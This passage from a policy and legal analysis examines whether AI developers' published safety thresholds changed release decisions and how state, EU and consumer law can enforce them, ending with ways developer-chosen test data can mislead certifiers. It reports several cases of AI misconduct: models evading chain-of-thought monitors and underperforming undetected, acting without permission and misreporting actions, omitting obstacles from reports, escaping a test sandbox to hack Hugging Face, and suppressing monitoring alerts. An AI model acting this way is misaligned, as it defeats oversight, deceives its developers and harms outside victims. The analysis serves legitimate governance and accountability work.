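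It is less clear whether OpenAI did everything its framework required. At the Critical level, the framework requires a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026). OpenAI paused only the work that lacked its new controls. On 18 August it wrote that it had defined stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks and had started to implement them, but it did not say when the standard was complete. A partial pause was enough if OpenAI had already specified the standard by 7 August; otherwise, the framework arguably required a full halt. OpenAI could also argue that on 7 August it only suspected Astra was Critical, and that the duty to halt began with the designation on 1 September, by which time it considered the safeguards adequate.

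The length of the delay is also uncertain. Astra came out 27 days after the first announcement, but OpenAI didn't give the originally planned date in its posts, so the delay might have been a month or only a few days.

### Whether Astra's safeguards were good enough

OpenAI's framework allowed the company to release Astra once safeguards "sufficiently" minimised the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as classifiers and account monitoring, may have caught many of the requests that Astra did not refuse. But OpenAI had published no maximum failure rate, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a 91.5% refusal rate was sufficient.

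OpenAI also worried that Astra might attack systems on its own initiative. In a test inspired by the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page from two days later, put Sol at 48% on what seems to be the same test. The gap hardly affects the comparison between the models, but if a framework set a limit at 50%, it would determine whether Sol exceeded it.

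In later simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. These results don't directly contradict OpenAI's, since a model can leave one kind of target alone and attack another, but they show how much a verdict on "staying within scope" depends on which test the developer chooses.

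One safeguard was also weaker for Astra than for earlier models. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating details in it. In tests, Astra could underperform undetected when told to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when asked to perform certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI pointed out that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer rules overall.

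That was a defensible judgement, and OpenAI's publication of the bad result was useful. But a rule such as "no release if the monitors miss more than 1 in 100 acts of sabotage" would have forced the company to find out whether the weaker monitoring was good enough. Under the existing framework, it could weigh worse monitoring against better alignment and decide that the combination was acceptable.

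The most visible change to the release was that OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It planned to admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) links the restriction to the need to deploy such a model safely. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Holding back the best features therefore cost OpenAI some revenue in the short run. But it also suited a business that sells those features to vetted customers, so commercial interest and safety weren't entirely opposed.

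The case is reasonably good evidence that a threshold stated in words can change a release. OpenAI acted before it was sure, and the monitoring and paused work took up computing power and time. The break-in makes it impossible to tell how much OpenAI would have done because of the threshold alone.

### More Critical models

OpenAI released its next Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in late October, less than eight weeks after Astra. Terra operates desktop software, and OpenAI made it available to developers and to all users on several paid plans. It kept the protections built for Astra and cost $1 per million input tokens, half the price of its predecessor. OpenAI says Terra matched Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token.

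Two more models followed in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. In an internal test on recent flaws in V8 and Chrome, Astra ran code of the attacker's choice in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. No model broke into a fully protected target, and Irregular's 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

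These results triggered no new requirement, because Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale. A model that scores 22 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra gets the same label. OpenAI tightened its default restrictions on risky cyber requests anyway, and accepted that this made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for some permitted security work. The published scale doesn't specify how much stronger the safeguards should become as the models improve.

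Some observers thought the releases undid the earlier caution. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* criticizes OpenAI for openly selling capabilities that it had reserved for vetted security teams two weeks before. The models do have these capabilities, but default restrictions limit how much of them an ordinary customer can use. The strength of the objection depends on how easily attackers can get around those restrictions. OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance worsen in early tests of both models and responded by changing what they refuse. thezvi judges that this only partly fixed the problem.

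A developer can release Critical models as ordinary products without breaching its commitments, because it can reuse safeguards it has already built. After the first such release, though, a threshold like this rarely causes a visible delay, and its remaining effect depends on safeguards that outsiders can't easily measure.

GPT-6.2 Astra also reached a second threshold, the High level for AI self-improvement, which means it can contribute to building better AI systems. It is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to the public. Before widening its use inside the company, OpenAI evaluated the model's behaviour, isolated its research systems more strictly and created Control Room, a central system that monitors models and can stop them. The case fits the test for constraint fairly well, because the threshold was public, the model reached it and OpenAI added safeguards. thezvi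 praises OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached High, but doubts that the precautions would be enough when they mattered most.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the unpublished standard

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 was not based on a published threshold. The company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or gave an inaccurate account of its actions.

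Jain described a trade-off. The model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, which customers would presumably welcome, but a more persistent model may also push past limits it should respect. The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which notes that the original *Wall Street Journal* report didn't name the evaluations.

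OpenAI does not appear to have based the decision on a published number. Its framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, whereas Jain's complaints were about the model's conduct. In November, OpenAI said that it holds models back when it needs more time to meet "our safety standards", and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example. It gave no numerical value for those standards. OpenAI told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, that Jain also oversees the leaders responsible for the capability areas. The same executive is therefore responsible for both the published thresholds and the unpublished standards.

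Developers sometimes restrain themselves without having committed to a numerical threshold. OpenAI gave up a flagship launch the day before its annual developer conference, although no public document required it to. A company that cares about its reputation or about safety can hold back a model for good reasons it never wrote down.

The weakness of such a standard became clear seven weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the passages thezvi quotes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

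GPT-6.2 Astra may have been far more honest than the shelved model and only slightly less so than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI disclosed the problem and says it is investigating the causes. Alternatively, OpenAI may have lowered its standard to avoid skipping a second launch. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. This timing gave OpenAI a motive to lower its standard, but it doesn't show that OpenAI did so.

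If OpenAI had committed in August to a maximum rate for reports that omit a known obstacle, say 5%, readers could check both models against that limit. Instead, they know that GPT-6.1 Astra failed and GPT-6.2 Astra passed, but not whether OpenAI applied the same test to both.

### Pauses in training

Developers have also stopped or postponed training for reasons other than thresholds. On 20 September, an OpenAI model got around a block on internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It responded to the incident by suspending training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

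Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom. Both pauses slowed development and were probably expensive. But neither company has tied its pause to a published threshold, so the pauses are evidence that the companies were cautious, not that their frameworks changed a decision.

### xAI, Google and Meta

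xAI's former criteria should have been the easiest for outsiders to apply, since they were numbers published in advance. But a limit constrains a developer only when a model comes near to breaking it, and xAI's limit on dishonesty was lenient. If xAI released a model that scored just below 50%, it complied with its framework without showing that it would ever hold one back.

Without a timely report, outsiders can't tell whether a model reached a threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The news report *Open AI CEO Sam Altman* (2025) describes this as part of a wider decline in reporting and also criticises Google for publishing its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late. When a report is late, customers use the model before outsiders can check it, although the developer may still have run the tests and taken the results into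 account. If a developer also decides which models count as frontier models, it can choose which ones it has to report on.

A similar but less documented case than that of GPT-6.1 Astra comes from Meta. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. A framework should lead to a delay when safeguards aren't ready, but Zuckerberg referred only to general concerns and didn't identify a threshold or a result.

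### Scoring companies from public documents

Which individual cases are available to study depends heavily on which decisions became news. Scorecards partly avoid this selection because they use the same questions for every company. The most detailed one covers the voluntary commitments that companies began making to the White House in 2023, which contained no thresholds.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They then looked for evidence in documents the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. Even with narrow questions and the same documents,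 they agreed on only 363 pairs, about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

| Company | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | 83% |
| Google | 80% |
| Meta, Amazon | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 52%. The published list omits Salesforce, the sixteenth company. The six highest scores in the list also average 77%, while Wang and colleagues give 74% for those companies, so small differences near the top deserve little weight. But the broad pattern is clearer, since all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, did better than the other ten companies, and companies that signed first did better than those that signed later. Apple also had much less time, since it joined only in July 2024.

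The 16 companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%, or 8 of 48 possible points (three indicators per company). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two indicators, and eleven companies met none. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme against insider threats.

Any of the eleven companies may have protected its weights but kept the arrangements quiet to avoid helping thieves, and this method scores silence the same as neglect. Some of the eleven hardly develop models, so the commitment didn't suit them well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these problems, but they note that each of the three practices had been disclosed by at least one company, so others could probably reveal more without much danger.

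The method can also be too generous, because a company can meet an indicator without doing much about the underlying harm. The highest average, 92%, was for marking audio and images as AI-generated, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents some abuse from being detected.

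Newer scorecards grade safety frameworks instead of the White House commitments. The median score in the 2025 evaluation was about 18%, and the progress the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 suggests that companies are getting better at writing frameworks. But a company could raise its score considerably by publishing a detailed threshold that its models are years away from reaching.

Scores based on public documents also can't show what a company would have done without its promise. OpenAI might have tested its models for flaws anyway, because customers dislike faulty products. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report after six months on what they did for each commitment, and especially on whether they changed anything because of it. Such reports would help with thresholds too. Alder could report that it built its filter in March because it expected Heron to reach 60% in June.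 This would still be Alder's own account of its motives, but outsiders could compare it with the dates of the work.

### Delays that leave no trace

Public records can also make thresholds look weaker than they are. Suppose Alder tests ten models over three years. Because of its thresholds, it abandons two during training and spends an extra month on the filter for a third, but it announces none of this. The thresholds changed three of the ten decisions, but the public sees only eight ordinary releases.

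A developer has good reasons to keep quiet about withholding a model. Disclosure may reveal its research plans, worry investors or show attackers what a similar model could do. The public heard about GPT-6.1 Astra partly because OpenAI had a launch planned and an executive willing to discuss it with a newspaper. If the company had stopped the model in June, before anyone expected a launch, the public might not have heard about it.

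The earlier a threshold affects a company's plans, the less evidence it leaves. A company that expects its next model to be good at hacking may remove some training data or start work on monitoring a year ahead. The safeguards are then ready by the time the model reaches the threshold, and the company launches it on schedule. A rival that ignored the problem until the last moment and then delayed its model by two months would look more constrained by its threshold.

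Companies can also attribute a delay to safety when it had another cause. If Alder postpones Heron because it is short of servers, it can tell reporters that it is taking extra time for safety. A count of announced delays would miss unannounced ones and include some that had nothing to do with a threshold, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Researchers would learn more about whether thresholds change release decisions if developers kept a dated log of each time they compared a model with a threshold, including models they never released. Each entry could give the version of the framework in force, the result, the decision and the release date planned at the time. Much of this could stay confidential for a while, but someone outside the company would need to see each entry when it was made. Otherwise the company could write the log after it knew how each decision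 had turned out.

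## When a published commitment can be enforced in law

Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own threshold risked bad publicity but probably no penalty. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The EU imposes duties on developers and accepts a voluntary code as one way to meet them. Older laws against deceptive and unfair business practices also cover AI companies, and California used those laws when it sued OpenAI in November 2026.

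### California's SB 53

In *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, Hirst and Hossain describe SB 53 as the first American law to regulate frontier developers. Its main duties apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Such a company must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds and checks whether a model has reached them, which safeguards it applies, and how it uses the results when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

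The company also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about these risks or how well it follows its framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, a civil fine for each violation that depends on its severity. To show that a company broke its framework, the Attorney General has to prove what the framework required and that the company did something else, but not that anyone came to harm. How easy that is depends on what Alder wrote:

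| What Alder does | Likely result under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Releases Heron with a filter that lets through 30 in 1,000 harmful requests, while its framework sets a limit of 1 in 100 | Alder has broken its own framework |
| Loosens the limit to 1 in 20, then releases Heron with the same filter | No breach, if Alder publishes the change and a justification in time |
| Promises only "appropriate" safeguards and releases Heron with the same filter | A breach is very hard to prove |
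| Publishes the filter's successful second test and leaves out the failed first one | Possibly a misleading statement, depending on the wording |

A company can therefore avoid a breach by changing its framework first. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. SB 53 doesn't require advance notice or anyone's consent, and it sets no standard for the justification. Alder could still loosen its limit and release Heron on the same day to avoid a ten-week wait, although it would have to defend the change in public.

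It may also be unclear which document the company has to follow. SB 53 requires OpenAI to have a framework and follow it. If a court decided that only the Frontier Governance Framework counts, OpenAI could break a promise in its Preparedness Framework without breaching that duty. The ban on misleading statements might still apply.

The state also needs a way to learn of breaches. SB 53 requires large developers to send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger. But a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside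 a test designed to provoke it. A model could escape a sandbox and read another company's files without meeting either definition.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's amended law is similar to California's. Large frontier developers must publish a framework and report critical safety incidents to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation, as Schwab notes in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*. The state's attorney general can sue for civil penalties and, as in California, would have to prove that the company did not do what it promised.

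Schwab thinks the new office lacks the expertise for its job. But the office can make rules, so New York can add detail without passing another law.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the developer has promised to do so. A developer that signs the Code of Practice gets a recognised way to show that it meets these duties. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

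The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Competitors and members of the public can't bring a case under them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, or that refuses to hand over information or give access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also test a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

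Suppose Alder signs the Code and then exceeds its own 1 in 100 limit. The Commission would still have to show that Alder had breached the Act, but Alder could hardly cite the Code as proof of compliance. Loosening the limit beforehand would help Alder less than it would in California, because the Commission can ask whether Heron's remaining risk is acceptable even if Alder's framework permits it.

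### Deception and unfair practices

American consumer law treats a published threshold as a statement to the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against a company whose claims would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It can also act against unfair practices that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and the benefits don't outweigh.

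An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. If the FTC wins a case of this kind, it usually gets an order governing the company's future conduct and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Consumers can't sue under the FTC's statute.

Deception law works best against claims about the present. If Alder advertises a filter that lets through at most 1 in 100 harmful requests, and its own tests show 3 in 100, the claim is false. A promise about future models is harder to attack because a company can change its mind without having lied, and it faces much less legal risk if it revises its framework openly. A regulator would have to show that Alder never intended to keep the promise, or that it kept repeating the promise after it had stopped following it.

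California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice that breaks another statute can count as "unlawful", so a breach of SB 53 might also violate this law. The Attorney General can sue without showing that any particular customer lost money. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, which would exclude most people who merely relied on a safety promise.

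### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment it believed was isolated. Agents running on the models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). About 700 agents allegedly took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

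OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself, and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. They still suggest that the Hugging Face attack wasn't isolated. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems.

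### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state makes two claims in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

The state alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how it develops and tests models. OpenAI had described robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. According to the state, the company deliberately omitted or removed safeguards in testing that it uses in its released models, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and continued despite evidence that its precautions were too weak. The state also treats accessing other people's systems without permission as a separate violation.

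The other claim, public nuisance, doesn't require OpenAI to have promised anything. It covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers anyone who depends on connected computers, and that the potential harm outweighs the testing's social value.

California is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct, return any money or property it acquired through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

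OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against instructions. If other developers have the same problem, that could help OpenAI argue that its testing was reasonable by industry standards. Pointing to other developers would be a weak answer to the deception claim, which concerns what OpenAI told people about its own practices. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

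The suit doesn't directly test SB 53 or a capability threshold. The state cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute on the first page, but not SB 53, and its introduction mentions neither SB 53 nor the Preparedness Framework. Its closest allegation is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That could include a breach of a published framework, but the surrounding examples concern monitoring and containment, not whether a model had crossed a threshold such as High or Critical.

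California probably had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. They let the state ask a court to change what OpenAI does and to take away its profits, whereas SB 53 mainly offers a civil penalty. SB 53 also concerns catastrophic risk, and the state might struggle to connect a break-in at one company with 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which the Unfair Competition Law doesn't require it to do.

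The outcome could still affect thresholds. If a court finds that OpenAI's general assurances about monitoring were misleading because its practice fell short, a developer that publishes a limit and secretly exceeds it would have a weaker defense than OpenAI, since a numerical claim is easier to prove false. If California loses because the assurances were too general to mislead anyone, developers will learn that general wording is legally safer than a numerical limit.

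### Contracts

Customers can also make a threshold binding by writing it into a contract. The California Attorney General's Office reminds businesses in its *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* that they may be liable under contract and tort law (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence) if their use of AI causes harm.

Suppose a hospital group buys access to Heron on condition that the filter lets through at most 1 in 100 harmful requests. If Alder breaks that condition, the group can sue, and may be able to cancel the deal. It would have to prove the breach and, to recover money, its loss. Under a contract, unlike under SB 53, Alder can't loosen the limit on its own, because the customer has to agree. But a customer can claim only for its own losses, and the victims of a biological attack would mostly be people who had never dealt with Alder. A customer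 might also accept a looser limit in return for a lower price.

### Penalties and the gain from breaking a promise

The maximum legal penalties mean little without a comparison to revenue, so the table uses a developer with revenue of $40 billion a year, or about $76,000 a minute. It counts each of 80 incidents as one violation under the two state laws.

| Penalty | Total | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
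| California's Unfair Competition Law: $2,500 per violation, two defendants | $400,000 | About 5 minutes |
| Florida's equivalent: up to $10,000 per violation, one defendant | $800,000 | About 11 minutes |
| A single penalty of $1 million | $1 million | About 13 minutes |
| EU AI Act: 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | About 11 days |

The Florida figure comes from the state's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint has ten counts, including deceptive practices and public nuisance.

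State penalties can become much larger if a court counts a misleading statement as one violation for every person it misled, rather than as a single violation. If Alder had misled a million Californians, a penalty of $2,500 for each would come to $2.5 billion, more than the EU's maximum for the developer in the table. The total is hard to predict because it depends on how the court counts, and a developer deciding whether to break a promise may well assume the low figure.

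To deter a company from breaking its promise, a penalty has to outweigh what the company would gain. In the earlier example, loosening the filter's limit saved Alder $120 million compared with waiting ten weeks. At $2,500 per violation, a state would have to prove 48,000 violations to cancel that gain. The penalty has to be larger still if the company might not be caught. If Alder thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that a regulator discovers and proves the breach, the penalty has to exceed $480 million. A fine of $1.2 billion would deter Alder if that chance were above 1 in 10.

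These figures may understate what deterrence requires. A developer with $40 billion in revenue would probably lose far more than $20 million for each week it delayed its main model, so it would gain more than Alder by breaking the promise.

### Orders, disclosure and reputation

A court order can cost a developer more than a fine because it can delay a release. Delay costs Alder $20 million a week, so an order that kept Heron off the market for six weeks would cost as much as a $120 million fine. A judge could also address the danger directly by requiring Alder to keep test models off the internet, fix its monitoring before the next run or let an inspector check its work. A company that breaks such an order faces further penalties for contempt of court, and the court then decides whether the company obeyed the order, not what its framework meant.

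Courts are cautious about ordering a company to keep a safety commitment. An order to use "adequate" safeguards would be as vague as the framework it enforces. A detailed order requires technical knowledge that few judges have, and it may go out of date, as tests do. A clear published threshold would help because a judge could order the company to keep to it.

Legal action also brings out information. The figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI's dealings with the Attorney General's Office, but the state complains that it otherwise received little. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state describing OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. A lawsuit gives the state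 stronger powers to demand documents and question staff under oath, so the case may reveal how OpenAI ran its tests even if California recovers no money.

If courts punish companies mainly for what they disclose, companies will probably disclose less. The state now uses some of OpenAI's disclosures against it, including a report in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A competitor that looked less carefully for such incidents, or kept worse records, would have given a prosecutor less to quote. Reducing penalties for companies that report promptly, and increasing them for companies that conceal incidents, would weaken the incentive to disclose less.

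Damage to their reputation probably deters developers more than any state penalty in the table. Alder expected to lose $80 million through bad publicity and resignations if it loosened its limit, 200 times the $400,000 in penalties for the 80 violations. A lawsuit increases and prolongs that damage. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). At least eight states were already suing the company over its chatbot. Executives may also care about their own liability, and Florida named Sam Altman personally as a defendant.

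But reputation is a less reliable guide to danger than a threshold. The public notices a dramatic break-in more readily than a filter that lets through 3% of harmful requests instead of 1%, even when the filter creates more risk.

### Whether enforcement rewards vague promises

If the law punishes a company for breaking its own promises, the company can most easily avoid liability by promising less. Schwab calls this a perverse incentive in the RAISE Act, saying that developers will write frameworks to minimise the risk of a legal finding against them rather than the risk of catastrophe.

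Alder's decision in January shows how this could happen. Its 1 in 100 limit brings $50 million in goodwill. Suppose a promise of "appropriate" safeguards would bring only $40 million, because some customers and recruits care about the difference, but would never force Alder to wait. If the filter fails (a 10% chance), Alder loosens the numerical limit at a cost of $80 million or, if the penalty is large enough, waits at a cost of $200 million.

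| Promise | Net benefit without a penalty | Net benefit with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100 | $50m − 10% of $80m = $42m | $50m − 10% of $200m = $30m |
| "Appropriate" safeguards | $40m | $40m |

The table assumes that Alder would also be penalized for loosening the limit to escape it, though SB 53 wouldn't penalize that. Without the penalty, Alder chooses the number but abandons it if the filter fails. With the penalty, Alder would keep to the number even then, so it chooses the vague promise instead, and the penalty that was supposed to make the threshold binding results in no threshold.

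Two changes offer some support for this worry, though their timing is at most suggestive. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to hold models back. xAI removed its two numbers at the end of June. But Anthropic explained its change by pointing to its competitors, and xAI had kept both numbers when it rewrote its framework for SB 53 in December 2025.

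One reply is to prescribe what every framework must contain. SB 53 already does this to some extent, since a company has to describe its thresholds, though they don't have to be numerical or strict. A law could go further and require a metric, a value, a test protocol and an action for each threshold. That would rule out Alder's "appropriate", but Alder could still set its limit at 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100. Schwab therefore wants New York to set minimum criteria for an adequate framework and require frameworks to be checked against them, even though no authoritative standard exists yet.

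Standard metrics would make a lax limit easier to see. If every developer had to report the share of harmful requests its filter let through on the same kind of test, customers and regulators could compare Alder's 1 in 10 with Birch's 1 in 100, which they can't do when each company defines its own test. But developers would tune their filters to the common test, so whoever ran it would have to keep changing the requests.

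A duty that doesn't depend on the framework deals with the problem most directly. If Alder must keep the risk low whatever it has promised, a vague framework no longer protects it. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks and California's nuisance claim both work this way. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended version has no such ban.

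Independent duties are also vague. "Unreasonable risk" is no more precise than "appropriate safeguards", and a company can't be sure in advance whether it complies. But a regulator or court interprets the phrase, rather than the company. Their decisions may make it clearer over time, though AI models change much faster than courts decide cases. The most workable arrangement is probably to combine a general duty to keep risk low with published thresholds. A company that set a demanding threshold and met it would then have good evidence that it had done its duty. Alder would have a reason to choose 1 in 100 over "appropriate", because it could use the number to defend itself in court.

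### Whether federal law will override the states

In the United States, whether a published commitment can be enforced in law depends largely on Congress, which can override state laws. A 2025 proposal would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opposed it because he thought AI was changing so fast that it needed the flexibility states can provide, and the proposal failed that July, according to his office.

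In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a particular law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that when California sued OpenAI, Congress had not yet passed a pending comprehensive federal AI bill, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

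If a federal law overrode state rules on frontier models, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be most at risk because they regulate only those models. Consumer protection and nuisance law would be more likely to survive because they apply to every kind of business, though much would depend on the federal law's wording. A developer might then have no duty under state law to follow its framework, but could still face a suit like California's if it misled people about what it was doing.

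## How data supplied by the developer can mislead, and how it can be checked

Consumer law covers misleading statements as well as false ones, but someone must first notice that a statement is misleading. That is hard when the developer supplies the data and every figure in it is true.

### From the model to the certificate

Suppose Alder wants a certificate stating that Heron's filter lets through at most 1 in 100 harmful requests. An outside certifier will read Alder's file and decide whether to issue the certificate. Alder has made at least five choices before the certifier sees any numbers.

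| Choice | What Alder controls | How a true figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which version of Heron and its filter to test | Alder tests the filter on its strictest setting and relaxes it before launch |
| Prompts | Which harmful requests to send | Alder tests only in English, where the filter works best |
| Runs | How many times to run the test | Alder runs it ten times and uses the best result |
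| Scoring | What counts as a harmful answer | Alder treats incomplete instructions as harmless |
| Reporting | Which results go into the file | The file includes the 8 in 1,000 and omits the earlier 30 in 1,000 |

These choices add up. Suppose the filter lets through 3% of the harmful requests that users send. In English the rate is 2%, so Alder tests in English. If Alder also doesn't count incomplete answers, the rate falls to 1.4%. Alder then runs the test ten times, with 1,000 requests per run. In the best run, typically about 9 requests will get through. Alder can truthfully report a test result of 0.9%, less than a third of the real rate.

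Each choice also has a respectable explanation. Most of Heron's customers write in English, incomplete instructions are less dangerous, and repeating a test is good practice. If the certifier checks only whether 9 requests got through in the run Alder reported, she will find the figure correct.

Capability tests have a similar problem. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that some developers report results only with the safeguards on. That makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody found a jailbreak. Models that cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, can also distort the scoring, and NIST advises evaluators to write scoring functions that models can't easily game.

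The certifier can add to the problem when she writes the certificate. If she states that Heron "meets the 1 in 100 limit" but leaves out the version, the date and the language, readers will assume the certificate covers more than Alder tested.

### Reporting the best of several tests

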